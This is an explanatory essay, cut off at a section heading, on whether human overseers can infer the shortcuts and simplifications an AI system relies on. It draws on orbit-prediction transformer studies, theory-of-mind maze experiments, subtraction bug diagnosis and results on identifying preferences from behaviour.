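# Can people work out the shortcuts an AI system relies on?

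## What an AI system's shortcuts are and what it takes to know them

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. Training rewards right answers however the system reaches them, and the system often reaches them by a shortcut. A shortcut is a rule that relies on something that accompanies what makes an answer right in familiar cases, so it fails in cases where the two don't occur together. An overseer is a person responsible for noticing and correcting such errors, such as a user, operator, evaluator or researcher. An overseer who knew the shortcut could predict many of the errors.

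People often work out what someone else has missed and predict the mistake that will follow. A passenger who sees the driver head for a bridge that closed last week can conclude that the driver has not heard about the closure, predict the next turn, and explain why it will be wrong. The passenger needs only the driver's behaviour and some ordinary assumptions about drivers. Can overseers likewise work out what an AI system ignores by watching what it does, and use that to predict its mistakes?

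### A network that predicts orbits

Planetary motion is a good test case because physicists have had the right theory for three centuries. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems, each a sun with up to ten planets, and recorded each one as a list of positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

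Johannes Kepler could predict orbits by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton's laws give the same orbits from masses and forces, and they also cover cannonballs and tides. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), a news article about the study, Vafa says that both men had models that worked well on the one task, but Newton's ideas carried over to new ones. Researchers therefore need to give a network a new task to find out which sort of model it has.

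Vafa and colleagues call their method an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the set of functions it tends to learn when the data are too few to single one out. The researchers first specify the world model they want to test for by listing the quantities that determine what happens next, which together make up the state. For Newtonian orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then create small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, using 100 datasets of 100 examples, each with a different linear function of the state as the answer. They train a separate copy of the network a little further on each dataset (fine-tuning) and have it predict answers for orbits outside that dataset. Finally, they check which orbits consistently get similar answers across the copies. They do not mark the answers right or wrong, because many answers are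 defensible with so few examples.

The logic is easiest to see where there are only a few possible states and every answer is yes or no. Write φ(x) for the state behind an input x, and m(x) for the answer that a fine-tuned copy gives. Two numbers, taken over many datasets and many pairs of inputs, then sum up the network's bias:

- respecting state = the probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)
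- distinguishing state = 1 − the probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

The probe needs to measure both whether a network respects state and whether it distinguishes state, because a network that gave every input the same answer would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. Planets don't have just a few discrete states, so for orbits the researchers measured how similar the network's answers were and compared the result with an "oracle", a predictor with direct access to the true state. The orbit network did badly. It gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar ones.

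In a further test, the network had to predict force directly. By Newton's law, the force between a sun and a planet grows with both masses and falls with the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true force vectors for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They fine-tuned it again on the size of the force in thousands of two-body systems and drew five random samples of its answers ("galaxies"). They then ran a symbolic regression on each sample, which searches possible formulas for one that fits a set of numbers.

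| Sample | Formula that best fits the network's answers | Does distance (r) appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | F ∝ m₁m₂ / r² | yes |
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) | yes |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | no |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) | no |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | yes |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | no |

A formula search returns formulas like these when there is no simple law to find, so they shouldn't be read as rules written somewhere in the network. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had many rules of thumb, with a different law for each slice of data. The task was feasible, because the search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it was run on the answers of a very simple oracle, which uses the two known cases closest in true state.

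Two replies from February 2026 dispute what follows from this. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the 2025 study encoded positions. It cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues examined the released network, they could recover coordinates from its symbols with an R² of only about 0.86, which is too imprecise for working out a distance, let alone an inverse-square force.

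The researchers changed the training in three ways. They fed in positions as continuous numbers, added noise to past positions so that the network would learn to recover from small errors, and varied how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, the network's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (R² about 0.998) and the force only roughly (about 0.9). With two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Newton's equations need only the current and previous positions, and those two give the network too little history to fit a curve. The original failure was therefore not a fixed limit of transformers. However, the Keplerian network predicted orbits better, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Anyone choosing between the networks on accuracy would have picked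 the Keplerian one, even though it encoded the force less accurately.

This is good evidence that training choices determine which model a network learns, but weaker evidence that the 2025 problem has gone away. In the new study, all the planets orbit one sun of fixed strength, so the force depends only on position, whereas the earlier network also had to account for varying masses. The conclusion that the new network is "Newtonian" also depends on what a linear probe, a simple readout fitted to the network's internal activity, can detect.

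Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the network had learned the physics and that the test erased it. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activity. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force on 50 test sets outside the training range. After full fine-tuning of the kind that Vafa and colleagues used, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance, but not of mass. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

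Both findings can be true. A researcher who knows what to look for can sometimes read a quantity out of a network's activity even though that quantity doesn't guide what the network does on a new task. Vafa and colleagues had already made this point about linear probes. An overseer is concerned with the errors, and the adapted network made them. Still, these researchers disagree about what the network had learned, even though it was small, they had full access to its insides, and the right answer is in any physics textbook.

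### Shortcuts, simplifications and two kinds of model

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave "shortcut" its usual meaning in machine learning: a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. The rule fails because it relies on something other than what makes the answer right. A rule is therefore a shortcut only relative to some range of cases. When one planet orbits one sun, the orbit is an ellipse, and continuing the ellipse is a sound way to predict the planet's path. The same curve-fitting fails when there is a second heavy body or when the task is to find the force. The lay summary on the conference page for *From Kepler to Newton* uses "shortcut" in this way, for rules that predict motion without the forces behind it.

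A simplification is a feature of the world that an agent leaves out or treats coarsely when it decides what to do. Every agent simplifies, mostly without harm. Vafa and colleagues found an example in networks trained on Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. These networks almost always produce legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reproduce the whole board, it often got the board wrong, yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had kept enough of the position to determine which moves were legal and represented the rest coarsely. This does no harm when the task is to produce legal moves, but it could matter a good deal if the task were to judge which player is ahead. A rule that judged this from the legal moves alone would be a shortcut.

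A world model is whatever in an agent represents, or behaves as if it represented, how its surroundings work. Researchers disagree about whether to define it by the agent's internal activity or by its behaviour. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say a network has a world model if a simple function can read a simplified state of the world from its internal activity, subject to further conditions that rule out trivial cases. They point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and that calling the table a model of the game isn't useful. Vafa and colleagues define a world model by behaviour on new tasks. Neither side expects a world model to be complete. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by a floor plan of the living room, and according to the survey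 *World Models* (2026), such a model need only represent what useful prediction and control require.

A mental model is a person's working picture of how an AI system behaves, which they use to predict it. It is separate from the system's own world model, such as a robot's floor plan. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) uses a very simple version, a function m: x → {T, F} that marks whether the person trusts the AI to get each input right. People build mental models from limited contact with a system, so these models have gaps too. An overseer's mental model of an AI system can be accurate or false regardless of how good the system's world model is.

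### Three grades of success

"Understanding" a system can mean being able to predict its next output, predict where it will fail, or state the rule it uses. These differences are easy to miss while the system is working well.

In an invented example, an AI system at a depot sorts parcels into fragile and sturdy. In one week it handles 60 boxes of glassware, all with red tape, and 140 boxes of books, all with brown tape. The system sorts them by tape colour, but Ines, who oversees it, thinks it recognises glassware from the size and shape of the box. She correctly predicts all 200 outputs, and nothing that week gives her reason to doubt her theory. A colleague who had never seen the system would also score 200 by simply naming the right answer for each parcel.

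The colleague's score is the important one. When a system is nearly always right, anyone who knows the right answers can predict its outputs without knowing anything about the system. An astronomer with Newton's equations could have predicted the orbit network's next position to several decimal places without suspecting its trouble with forces.

A firm that makes soft toys starts sending parcels on Mondays, also with red tape, and the system marks them all as fragile. Ines notices that the system makes mistakes on Mondays, so she checks that day's parcels by hand. She can predict where the system fails for now, but she still can't say what it is doing. If the toy firm moves its deliveries to Thursday, she will be checking the wrong day. If the glassware shop switches to brown tape, the system will send a box of wine glasses down the chute for sturdy goods. Changes like these are distribution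 shifts, which are differences between the cases in which people trained or observed a system and the cases in which they use it. Somebody who knows that the system goes by the tape can predict both failures if they also know which parcels are fragile. They need both because the rule is enough to predict the system's answer but not to tell whether that answer is wrong.

Knowing the rule can also help people prevent failures. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a user study in which researchers planted faults in AI systems that played a combat game. One system stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood this rule could keep the AI working by using their own units to lure enemies out of that quadrant. Someone who knew only that the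 AI sometimes broke down could do little except switch it off.

An overseer who cannot tell where a system will fail must either check everything or take the output on trust. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in such a way that overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand their "relevant capacities and limitations", detect anomalies and decide when to override them. This duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I. Both dates were postponed from the Act's original timetable, under which all its rules would have applied by 2 August 2027.

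### The argument from other people

The case for optimism starts from what people already do with each other. Psychologists model part of this skill as inverse planning, in which an observer infers an agent's goals and beliefs by asking which ones would have made the observed actions likely. If that works on drivers and colleagues, perhaps it works on machines. Set out in full, the argument runs:

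1. People can infer the simplifications that other people make by watching what they do.
2. They can do this because behaviour carries enough information to pick out the simplification, given some assumptions about the agent: roughly what it is after, what it can perceive and what it finds easy.
3. Those assumptions hold for AI systems too, or nearly enough.
4. Therefore overseers can infer the simplifications and shortcuts of AI systems by watching what they do, and can predict failures from them.

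This argument depends on assumptions as well as on behaviour. The passenger can interpret the wrong turn because drivers want to arrive and do not head for closed bridges on purpose. Without those assumptions, the turn would fit many explanations, much as a week of parcels fitted both Ines's theory and the tape. If the assumptions are false of AI systems, more watching may only make an overseer more confident in a wrong explanation. Even if the argument fails, overseers can do things to an AI system that a passenger cannot do to a driver, such as running it again with one feature of the input changed or reading its internal activity while it works.

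## How people infer the simplifications other people make

The argument's first premise is that people can infer each other's simplifications by watching what they do. Psychologists study this skill as part of theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and knowledge to others. Much of the quantitative evidence comes from experiments with small on-screen mazes. These mazes are much simpler than a busy road, but they let researchers control an agent's goals and what it can see, and calculate what an ideal observer would conclude from its path.

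### Planning run backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express inverse planning as Bayes' rule. For an observer who wants to work out an agent's goal, it reads:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. On the right, the first term is the probability of those actions if the agent had that goal, and the second is the probability of the goal before the observer saw the actions. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right side for every candidate goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

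Assumptions about the agent enter through the first term on the right. Baker and colleagues assume that the agent incurs a penalty for every step until it reaches its goal, so it favours short routes, but that it doesn't always pick the best step. A parameter, β, sets how reliably it does. An observer who assumes a high β will treat a small detour as highly informative, while one who assumes a low β will attribute it to noise.

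In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, which the researchers described as an intelligent alien, move through a grid with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went round a wall with a gap, they rated the goal whose quickest route led through the gap as less likely. They didn't do this when the dot made the same detour round a solid wall, so they were taking into account a route the dot could have used but didn't.

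The best-fitting model allows the agent to change its goal occasionally, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings. A crude rule that picks whichever goal the dot last moved towards reached 0.96, so the high correlation alone is weak evidence for the model. Their predictions differ on only a few paths, such as those where the latest steps fit goals A and B equally well but an earlier detour favours A. On those paths, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, which the crude rule can't explain.

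Another of the experiments distinguishes the two more clearly. Baker and colleagues showed 23 people an agent's past routes and asked them to predict its route from a new starting point. A model that allows for stops along the way correlated at 0.96 with their predictions, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the crude rule. To make these predictions, people had to infer something about the agent that would still hold from a different starting point.

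The correlations measure how closely people agree with a model, so they are better evidence of how people reason than of how often they are right. In these models, the agent also sees the whole maze, so its beliefs match its surroundings, unlike those of the driver who hasn't heard about the closed bridge.

### What people leave out when they plan

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) propose a theory of what people leave out when they plan. They use the term "construal" for the simplified version of a task that a person plans with. In one of their examples, someone pulls a coffee table across a living room. If the person's construal includes how the table moves but not the couch, they will plan an easy pull and then back into the couch.

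In the theory, a construal c is a selection from all the causes and effects at work in the task. The person finds the best plan for this reduced task, π_c, and then has to carry it out in the real one. Ho and colleagues define the value of representing the task in this way as:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here U(π_c) is how well the plan works in the real living room, including the couch. C(c) is the mental effort the detail requires, which the researchers set equal to the number of causes and effects in the construal.

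As a made-up example of this trade-off, suppose a person in a maze loses one point for each step they take and one for each obstacle they keep in mind. If they ignore every obstacle, they take 16 steps, for a value of −16. If they attend to the one obstacle in their way, they take 12 steps, for a value of −13. Also attending to a second obstacle in a far corner doesn't shorten the route, so the value falls to −14. The best construal therefore includes only the obstacle in the way.

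Ho and colleagues tested whether people simplify like this by having 161 people navigate twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include when simplifying the maze. Because people may not remember their own awareness very well, the researchers then designed mazes with obstacles that lay far from the best route but mattered a lot for choosing it. Participants had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze, and the theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them. The theory predicted which obstacles people would uncover and how long they would look at them.

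To check whether people simply remember whatever they looked at or walked past, the researchers showed one new group the same patterns for the same length of time without asking them to plan, and had another group follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. The effect remained when they allowed for both groups' answers, and when they allowed for ten rival predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the best path. This is strong evidence that people plan in reduced versions of a task, at least in mazes. How they find a good reduction is still an open question, since the researchers' own program tried every possible selection of obstacles.

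Ho and colleagues learned what people had left out by testing their memories and tracking their mouse movements. Somebody who could only watch the route would have had much less to go on, because a person who ignores an obstacle in the far corner takes the same route as a person who keeps it in mind. If the theory is right, good planners mostly leave out details that make little difference to the result, so most of their simplifications should be hard to detect by watching them. An observer would notice such a simplification only when circumstances changed and the missing detail began to matter.

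### Telling an oversight from a preference

Someone who is standing in a bike lane might want to be hit by a bicycle, but it is much more likely that they haven't noticed the lane. This is the opening example in Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, who argue that an observer has to infer what people want and how they construe the situation at the same time. They extend Bayes' rule accordingly:

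P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In this formula, ζ is the observed path and R is the agent's reward function, which sets how much it wants each outcome. T is the real dynamics of the world, and T̃ is the construed dynamics, meaning how the world works in the version of the task in which the agent plans. Standard methods for inferring rewards from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, assume that the agent plans with T. An observer who assumes this cannot represent an oversight by the agent, and will tend to mistake one for an unusual preference.

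Rane and colleagues tested people on mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks. Some blocks have notches, shown in lighter blue, that people can walk through. Someone who doesn't notice the notches will treat the whole block as solid.

Suppose Janet goes through three of these mazes. In the first, both goals are in the open, and she goes to pink. In the other two, blocks surround the pink goal so that she can reach it only through the notches, and she goes to yellow both times. The numbers that follow are illustrative and don't come from the study. An observer initially considers four explanations equally likely and assumes that Janet has a 10% chance of slipping on each choice and going to the other goal.

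| Explanation | Choices it predicts | Probability of pink, yellow, yellow | Probability after watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, overlooks notches | pink, yellow, yellow | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 0.81 |
| Prefers pink, sees notches | pink, pink, pink | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks notches | yellow, yellow, yellow | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.09 |
| Prefers yellow, sees notches | yellow, yellow, yellow | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.09 |

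The third column adds up to 0.9, and dividing each entry by 0.9 gives the last column. The observer is now 81% sure that Janet prefers pink and has missed the notches. A second observer assumes that she sees the notches, which leaves only two explanations, with probabilities of 0.009 and 0.081. This observer is 90% sure that she prefers yellow.

If Janet comes to another maze with pink walled in, both observers will expect her to go to yellow. They could watch her solve many such mazes without discovering that they disagree, but they would find out if somebody pointed out the notches to her. The first observer gives a 76% chance that she would then go to pink, and the second gives 18%. As with Ines and her parcels, an observer can correctly predict what someone will do without understanding why.

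The first observer's success also depends on assuming from the start that Janet could plausibly miss the notches. If the observer thinks that only one person in ten misses them, the same three choices make it equally likely that Janet prefers pink or yellow.

In the real study, 100 participants watched replays of four simulated people, each going through three mazes. They answered true or false to whether each person realised that they could walk through notches, and whether that person preferred pink to yellow. In the hard case, which Janet illustrates, 70% were right about the preference. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the other 30% mistook an oversight for a preference. In the other three cases, 98% or 99% were right.

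Rane and colleagues compared these answers with two computer models. The model that inferred rewards and construals together had a correlation of 0.97 with people's judgments about preferences, compared with 0.76 for the model that inferred rewards alone. In the hard case, the rewards-only model assigned high probability to the wrong answer. Each correlation rests on only four data points, one for each simulated person, so the 70% result is more informative.

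The researchers also gave the participants a good deal of help by telling them that notches can be hard to see, that people might or might not be paying attention to the notches, and that everyone heads for their preferred colour if they think they can reach it. The participants therefore knew what the agents were aiming for and which single feature the agents might have missed. The study shows that many people can choose correctly between an oversight and a preference when given both explanations, but not whether they would have thought of the oversight by themselves.

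Ignoring construals can be costly in principle. Rane and colleagues consider two learners who work out a policy from the same person's behaviour, one allowing for a construal and the other not, and then act on it in the real task. They use an existing result to limit the difference between the two learners' performance:

difference ≤ γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max‖T − T̃‖₁

|R|max is the largest reward at stake, and the last term is the largest gap between the real and the construed dynamics. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9, the reward and the gap are multiplied by 90, and with γ at 0.99 by 9,900. This is a ceiling and most errors will be far below it, but it shows why a small oversight can badly mislead an observer when an agent is planning a long way ahead.

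### Agents who plan badly

Janet plans perfectly well for the maze as she construes it, but people also make mistakes because they don't think far enough ahead, mix up their goals or fumble an action. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of an observer who expects all three. The agent in this model plans only a limited number of steps before acting and then plans again, sometimes pursues a garbled version of its goal, and sometimes does something it didn't intend.

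One of their tests is a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that work only once. The agent simplifies the problem by judging its distance from a gem as if the doors weren't there. In one path, it unlocks the first of two doors between it and the red gem without collecting the other keys it will need, and gets stuck at the second. The 18 participants in the analysis picked red as the likely goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never get there. An older model, which allows only for random slips in single actions, shifted towards the yellow gem because the agent could still reach that one without a key.

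In another test, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word and produced "paer". People took this for a misspelling of "pear". The older model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Across all the paths, the new model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.87 in the gem test and 0.86 in the word test.

People were worse at identifying the mistakes themselves. Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake in the last two animations they saw and, if so, what it was. Nobody reported a mistake when there wasn't one. When there was one, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% in the word task, but participants correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. The researchers conclude that people can infer the goal behind a mistake without consciously recognising the mistake. This is useful for anyone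 who wants to help the agent, but it gives less support to the argument about overseers, who need to know what the mistake was to predict the next one.

Computers can do a version of this too. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) adds habits of attention to the theory of construals, then uses the combined theory to infer those habits from a person's behavior. For example, a driver from North Dakota may have learned to look out for ice, while one from southern California may have learned to ignore it. Given a record of someone's driving, the program searches for the habits that would have made that driving most likely.

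The researchers first tried this on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid world with ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 drives each, the program recovered the drivers' habits about ice and cones well, but their habits about parked cars less well. Crashing into a parked car carries such a large penalty that even a driver with a strong tendency to ignore parked cars will usually attend to them, so the tendency has little effect on the driving and is hard to detect. The problem could be worse for the overseer, because a dangerous habit that stays hidden in ordinary conditions may appear in unusual ones.

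Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a preference could explain behavior caused by an oversight. They simulated a driver who ignored ice, then fitted a model in which the driver notices everything but may like driving on ice. The driver simulated with the fitted model drove more erratically than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly drove over only one of the two ice patches the original had crossed. Some oversights therefore produce behavior that no preference of this kind can reproduce, so an observer with enough data can tell the two apart. In a more realistic simulator, with traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the program needed about 12 minutes of driving to estimate three habits. However, every driver whose habits it estimated was simulated, and the researchers supplied the drivers' goals and the list of possible habits.

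Observers may not always need to know a person's goals and beliefs to predict what that person will do. Anyone can predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light and then cross, without knowing where the pedestrian is going. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* with a system called ROTE. ROTE uses a language model to write many short computer programs that could have produced the behaviour so far, gives more weight to those that fit it best, and runs them to predict what comes next.

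To compare ROTE with people, the researchers asked ten volunteers to act out simple routines in a grid world. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a volunteer's behaviour and predicted the next five. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as these observers. It did better on some repetitive patterns, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, while the observers did better on patrolling clockwise and on purposeful tasks such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

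A program can predict behaviour well without identifying the simplification behind it. The program "Go to pink if there is a route with no blue in it, otherwise go to yellow" fits everything Janet did. But it contains nothing about what she wants or what she has failed to notice, so it predicts her behaviour wrongly once someone tells her about the notches. Jha and colleagues note that their work is only about predicting actions, and that nobody has yet established whether people use anything like these programs to think about each other.

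### How well people read each other outside the maze

Participants in a maze study can see everything that matters, and the researchers tell them which goals are possible. Everyday observers have to supply more of this information themselves, and they tend to draw on what they already know. Nickerson argues in *The Projective Way of Knowing* that people work out what a particular person knows by starting from their own knowledge. This generally works, because people who live in the same place and do the same things know many of the same facts. But people often do it uncritically, and so overestimate what others know.

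This habit would produce the second observer's error in the notches maze. Someone who knows about the notches and assumes that Janet does too will conclude that she prefers yellow. The habit could explain why three in ten participants got the hard case wrong, although the study didn't examine their reasons.

Knowing how an event turned out can make it harder to reason about what someone else believed about it, an effect psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Adults usually pass the simple tests of false belief that young children fail, but *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) reports that adults make this kind of error on a more sensitive measure. The effect may be small, since later studies with large samples found it to be less than half the size first reported, according to the Wikipedia article *Curse of knowledge*.

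Tullis and Feder test this more directly in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*. In four experiments, participants studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer, and their own knowledge consistently biased their estimates. *Predicting others' knowledge* reports three experiments in which people weighed several cues, giving more weight to the more informative ones, rather than automatically starting from their own knowledge. The two findings are compatible if people's own knowledge is a cue that is always available and hard to discount completely.

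Trying to see things from another person's point of view does not consistently make people better at judging that person. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments comparing participants who were asked to take another person's perspective with participants who were not. The tasks included reading emotions from faces and postures, telling fake smiles from real ones, spotting lies and predicting a spouse's preferences. If anything, taking the other person's perspective reduced accuracy overall, and it occasionally made people more confident.

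The instruction made participants less egocentric, but whatever they used in place of their own view was no more accurate. Eyal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming that their spouse shared their own. Relying on one's own view works well when the other person is similar, and discarding it helps only if there is something better to replace it with. In the final experiment, participants who talked to the other person became more accurate.

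These results are compatible with the maze studies, because few of the tasks involve watching someone pursue a goal step by step, and an instruction to try harder adds no new information. But the experiments cast doubt on the idea that observers can make up for a lack of evidence by using their imagination. *Through a looking glass, darkly*, a review of research on how people infer mental states, reaches the same conclusion. It suggests that the most widely effective way to become more accurate is to get the other person's perspective directly rather than infer it.

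People also overestimate their insight into others. Before running the experiments, Eyal and colleagues described them to 336 people, and 68% predicted that taking the other person's perspective would improve accuracy. Epley writes in Nautilus' *Why We Can't Get Over Ourselves* that people probably understand much less about the minds of their families, friends and colleagues than they would guess. An overseer's feeling that they understand somebody is therefore weak evidence that they do. That people manage well enough with each other doesn't prove they have this insight either, because they can ask questions and are often right to assume that others are like them.

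### When the possible errors are already known

School subtraction is one of the best examples of successful diagnosis. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, built a computer system to explain why a pupil was making a mistake, rather than just mark the answer wrong. They treated subtraction as a network of small procedures and attributed a pupil's consistent errors to a fault, or bug, somewhere in the network.

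Suppose a pupil works out 52 − 17 and writes 45, when the right answer is 35. The pupil may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. Or the pupil may be borrowing a ten for the units column and forgetting to take it off the tens, which gives 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. Repeating the question won't show which fault it is, and neither will setting 63 − 28, because both faults give 45 there too. A teacher who knows about both faults can tell them apart by setting 54 − 18. The first fault gives 44, the second gives 46, and a pupil who only made a careless slip the first time will probably write 36.

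A teacher who diagnoses the fault in this way can predict which new sums the pupil will get wrong and what answers the pupil will give, and knows what to correct. The diagnosis is possible because the teacher knows what the pupil is trying to do, has a short list of possible faults, and can choose a question on which those faults lead to different answers.

In *Repair Theory* (1980), Brown and VanLehn describe how their group built an extensive catalogue of precisely defined bugs by using two diagnostic systems, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, to analyse the work of thousands of students. They point out elsewhere that such a catalogue explains a student's errors only as a combination of bugs already in it. Repair theory was their attempt to predict which bugs would arise. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors had failed to diagnose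 about half of the children they analysed, even with catalogues. They failed even though subtraction has a handful of steps and one right answer, and the pupils had all been taught it by people who knew how it worked.

People can infer each other's simplifications, but the ability is narrower than the example of the driver and the bridge suggests. They need to know roughly what the other person is after and to consider the right oversight as a possible explanation. They also need to see the person in a situation where the oversight affects what they do, or be able to create one. The passenger, who knows that news of a closed road doesn't reach everybody, meets all these conditions. The most fragile condition is considering the right oversight. People think of possible oversights largely from their own experience of overlooking things, which serves them well with other people but may mislead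 them with an AI system. More observation won't necessarily help if they haven't considered the right one, since there are proofs that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour can leave its beliefs undetermined.

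## What behaviour alone can reveal about a system's model of the world

The argument's second premise is that a system's behaviour contains enough information to identify the simplification behind it. Whether this is true depends on the evidence rather than on people's skill, so researchers can study it by imagining an observer who never makes a reasoning error. If that observer is left with several possible explanations, no overseer can choose between them on the same evidence.

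*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map wrongly marks a highway as the delivery address. Someone who saw only the delivery could conclude either that the map was wrong or that the drone's goal was to drop things on roads. Actions depend on both beliefs and goals, so an observer who assumes different beliefs can usually explain the same actions by assuming different goals, and vice versa.

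### One policy, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) works out how far this trade-off goes. It splits an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's good sense and biases. The agent's policy, π, specifies what it does in every situation, and a planner and reward function together explain the agent if p(R) = π. The observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so watching the agent would add no information.

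Suppose a robot takes the shortest route to its charging point from every room in a building. At least three explanations fit:

- The robot wants to reach the charger (reward R) and plans well (planner p).
- It wants to avoid the charger (reward −R) and always does whatever serves that aim worst (planner −p).
- It wants nothing (a reward of zero everywhere), and its planner produces these routes whatever the reward is.

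All three predict the same movements in every room. Any reward function will fit if the observer pairs it with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the observed policy.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. The argument that this doesn't help has three steps:

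1. Running the planner of any explanation that fits on its reward function produces the policy. This takes only a few extra lines of code, so K(π) is at most slightly more than K(p, R).
2. Given the policy, a few more lines produce the explanation in which the agent wants nothing.
3. So that explanation is at most slightly longer than any other that fits, including the true one.

The explanation in which the robot wants to avoid the charger differs from the first by two minus signs, so it is about as simple. For people, the wrong explanation may even be simpler than the true one. A true account of a person has to include how strong each bias is, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate. A bare list of their choices doesn't have to separate the biased ones from the rest, so it is probably shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't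 prove it. Their proofs depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since somebody could design one that expresses the true explanation in a single character.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. In the notches maze, the researchers supplied one such assumption by telling participants what the agents' goals were.

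This result limits overseers less than it seems to. An observer with the complete policy can predict every output, and lacks only a way to tell which outputs are mistakes by the agent's own standards. Ines doesn't need to know the sorting system's standards to spot its mistakes, because a box of wine glasses is fragile regardless. But she doesn't have the complete policy. She has seen the system in some circumstances and needs to predict what it will do in others.

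### Two models that agree on every patient

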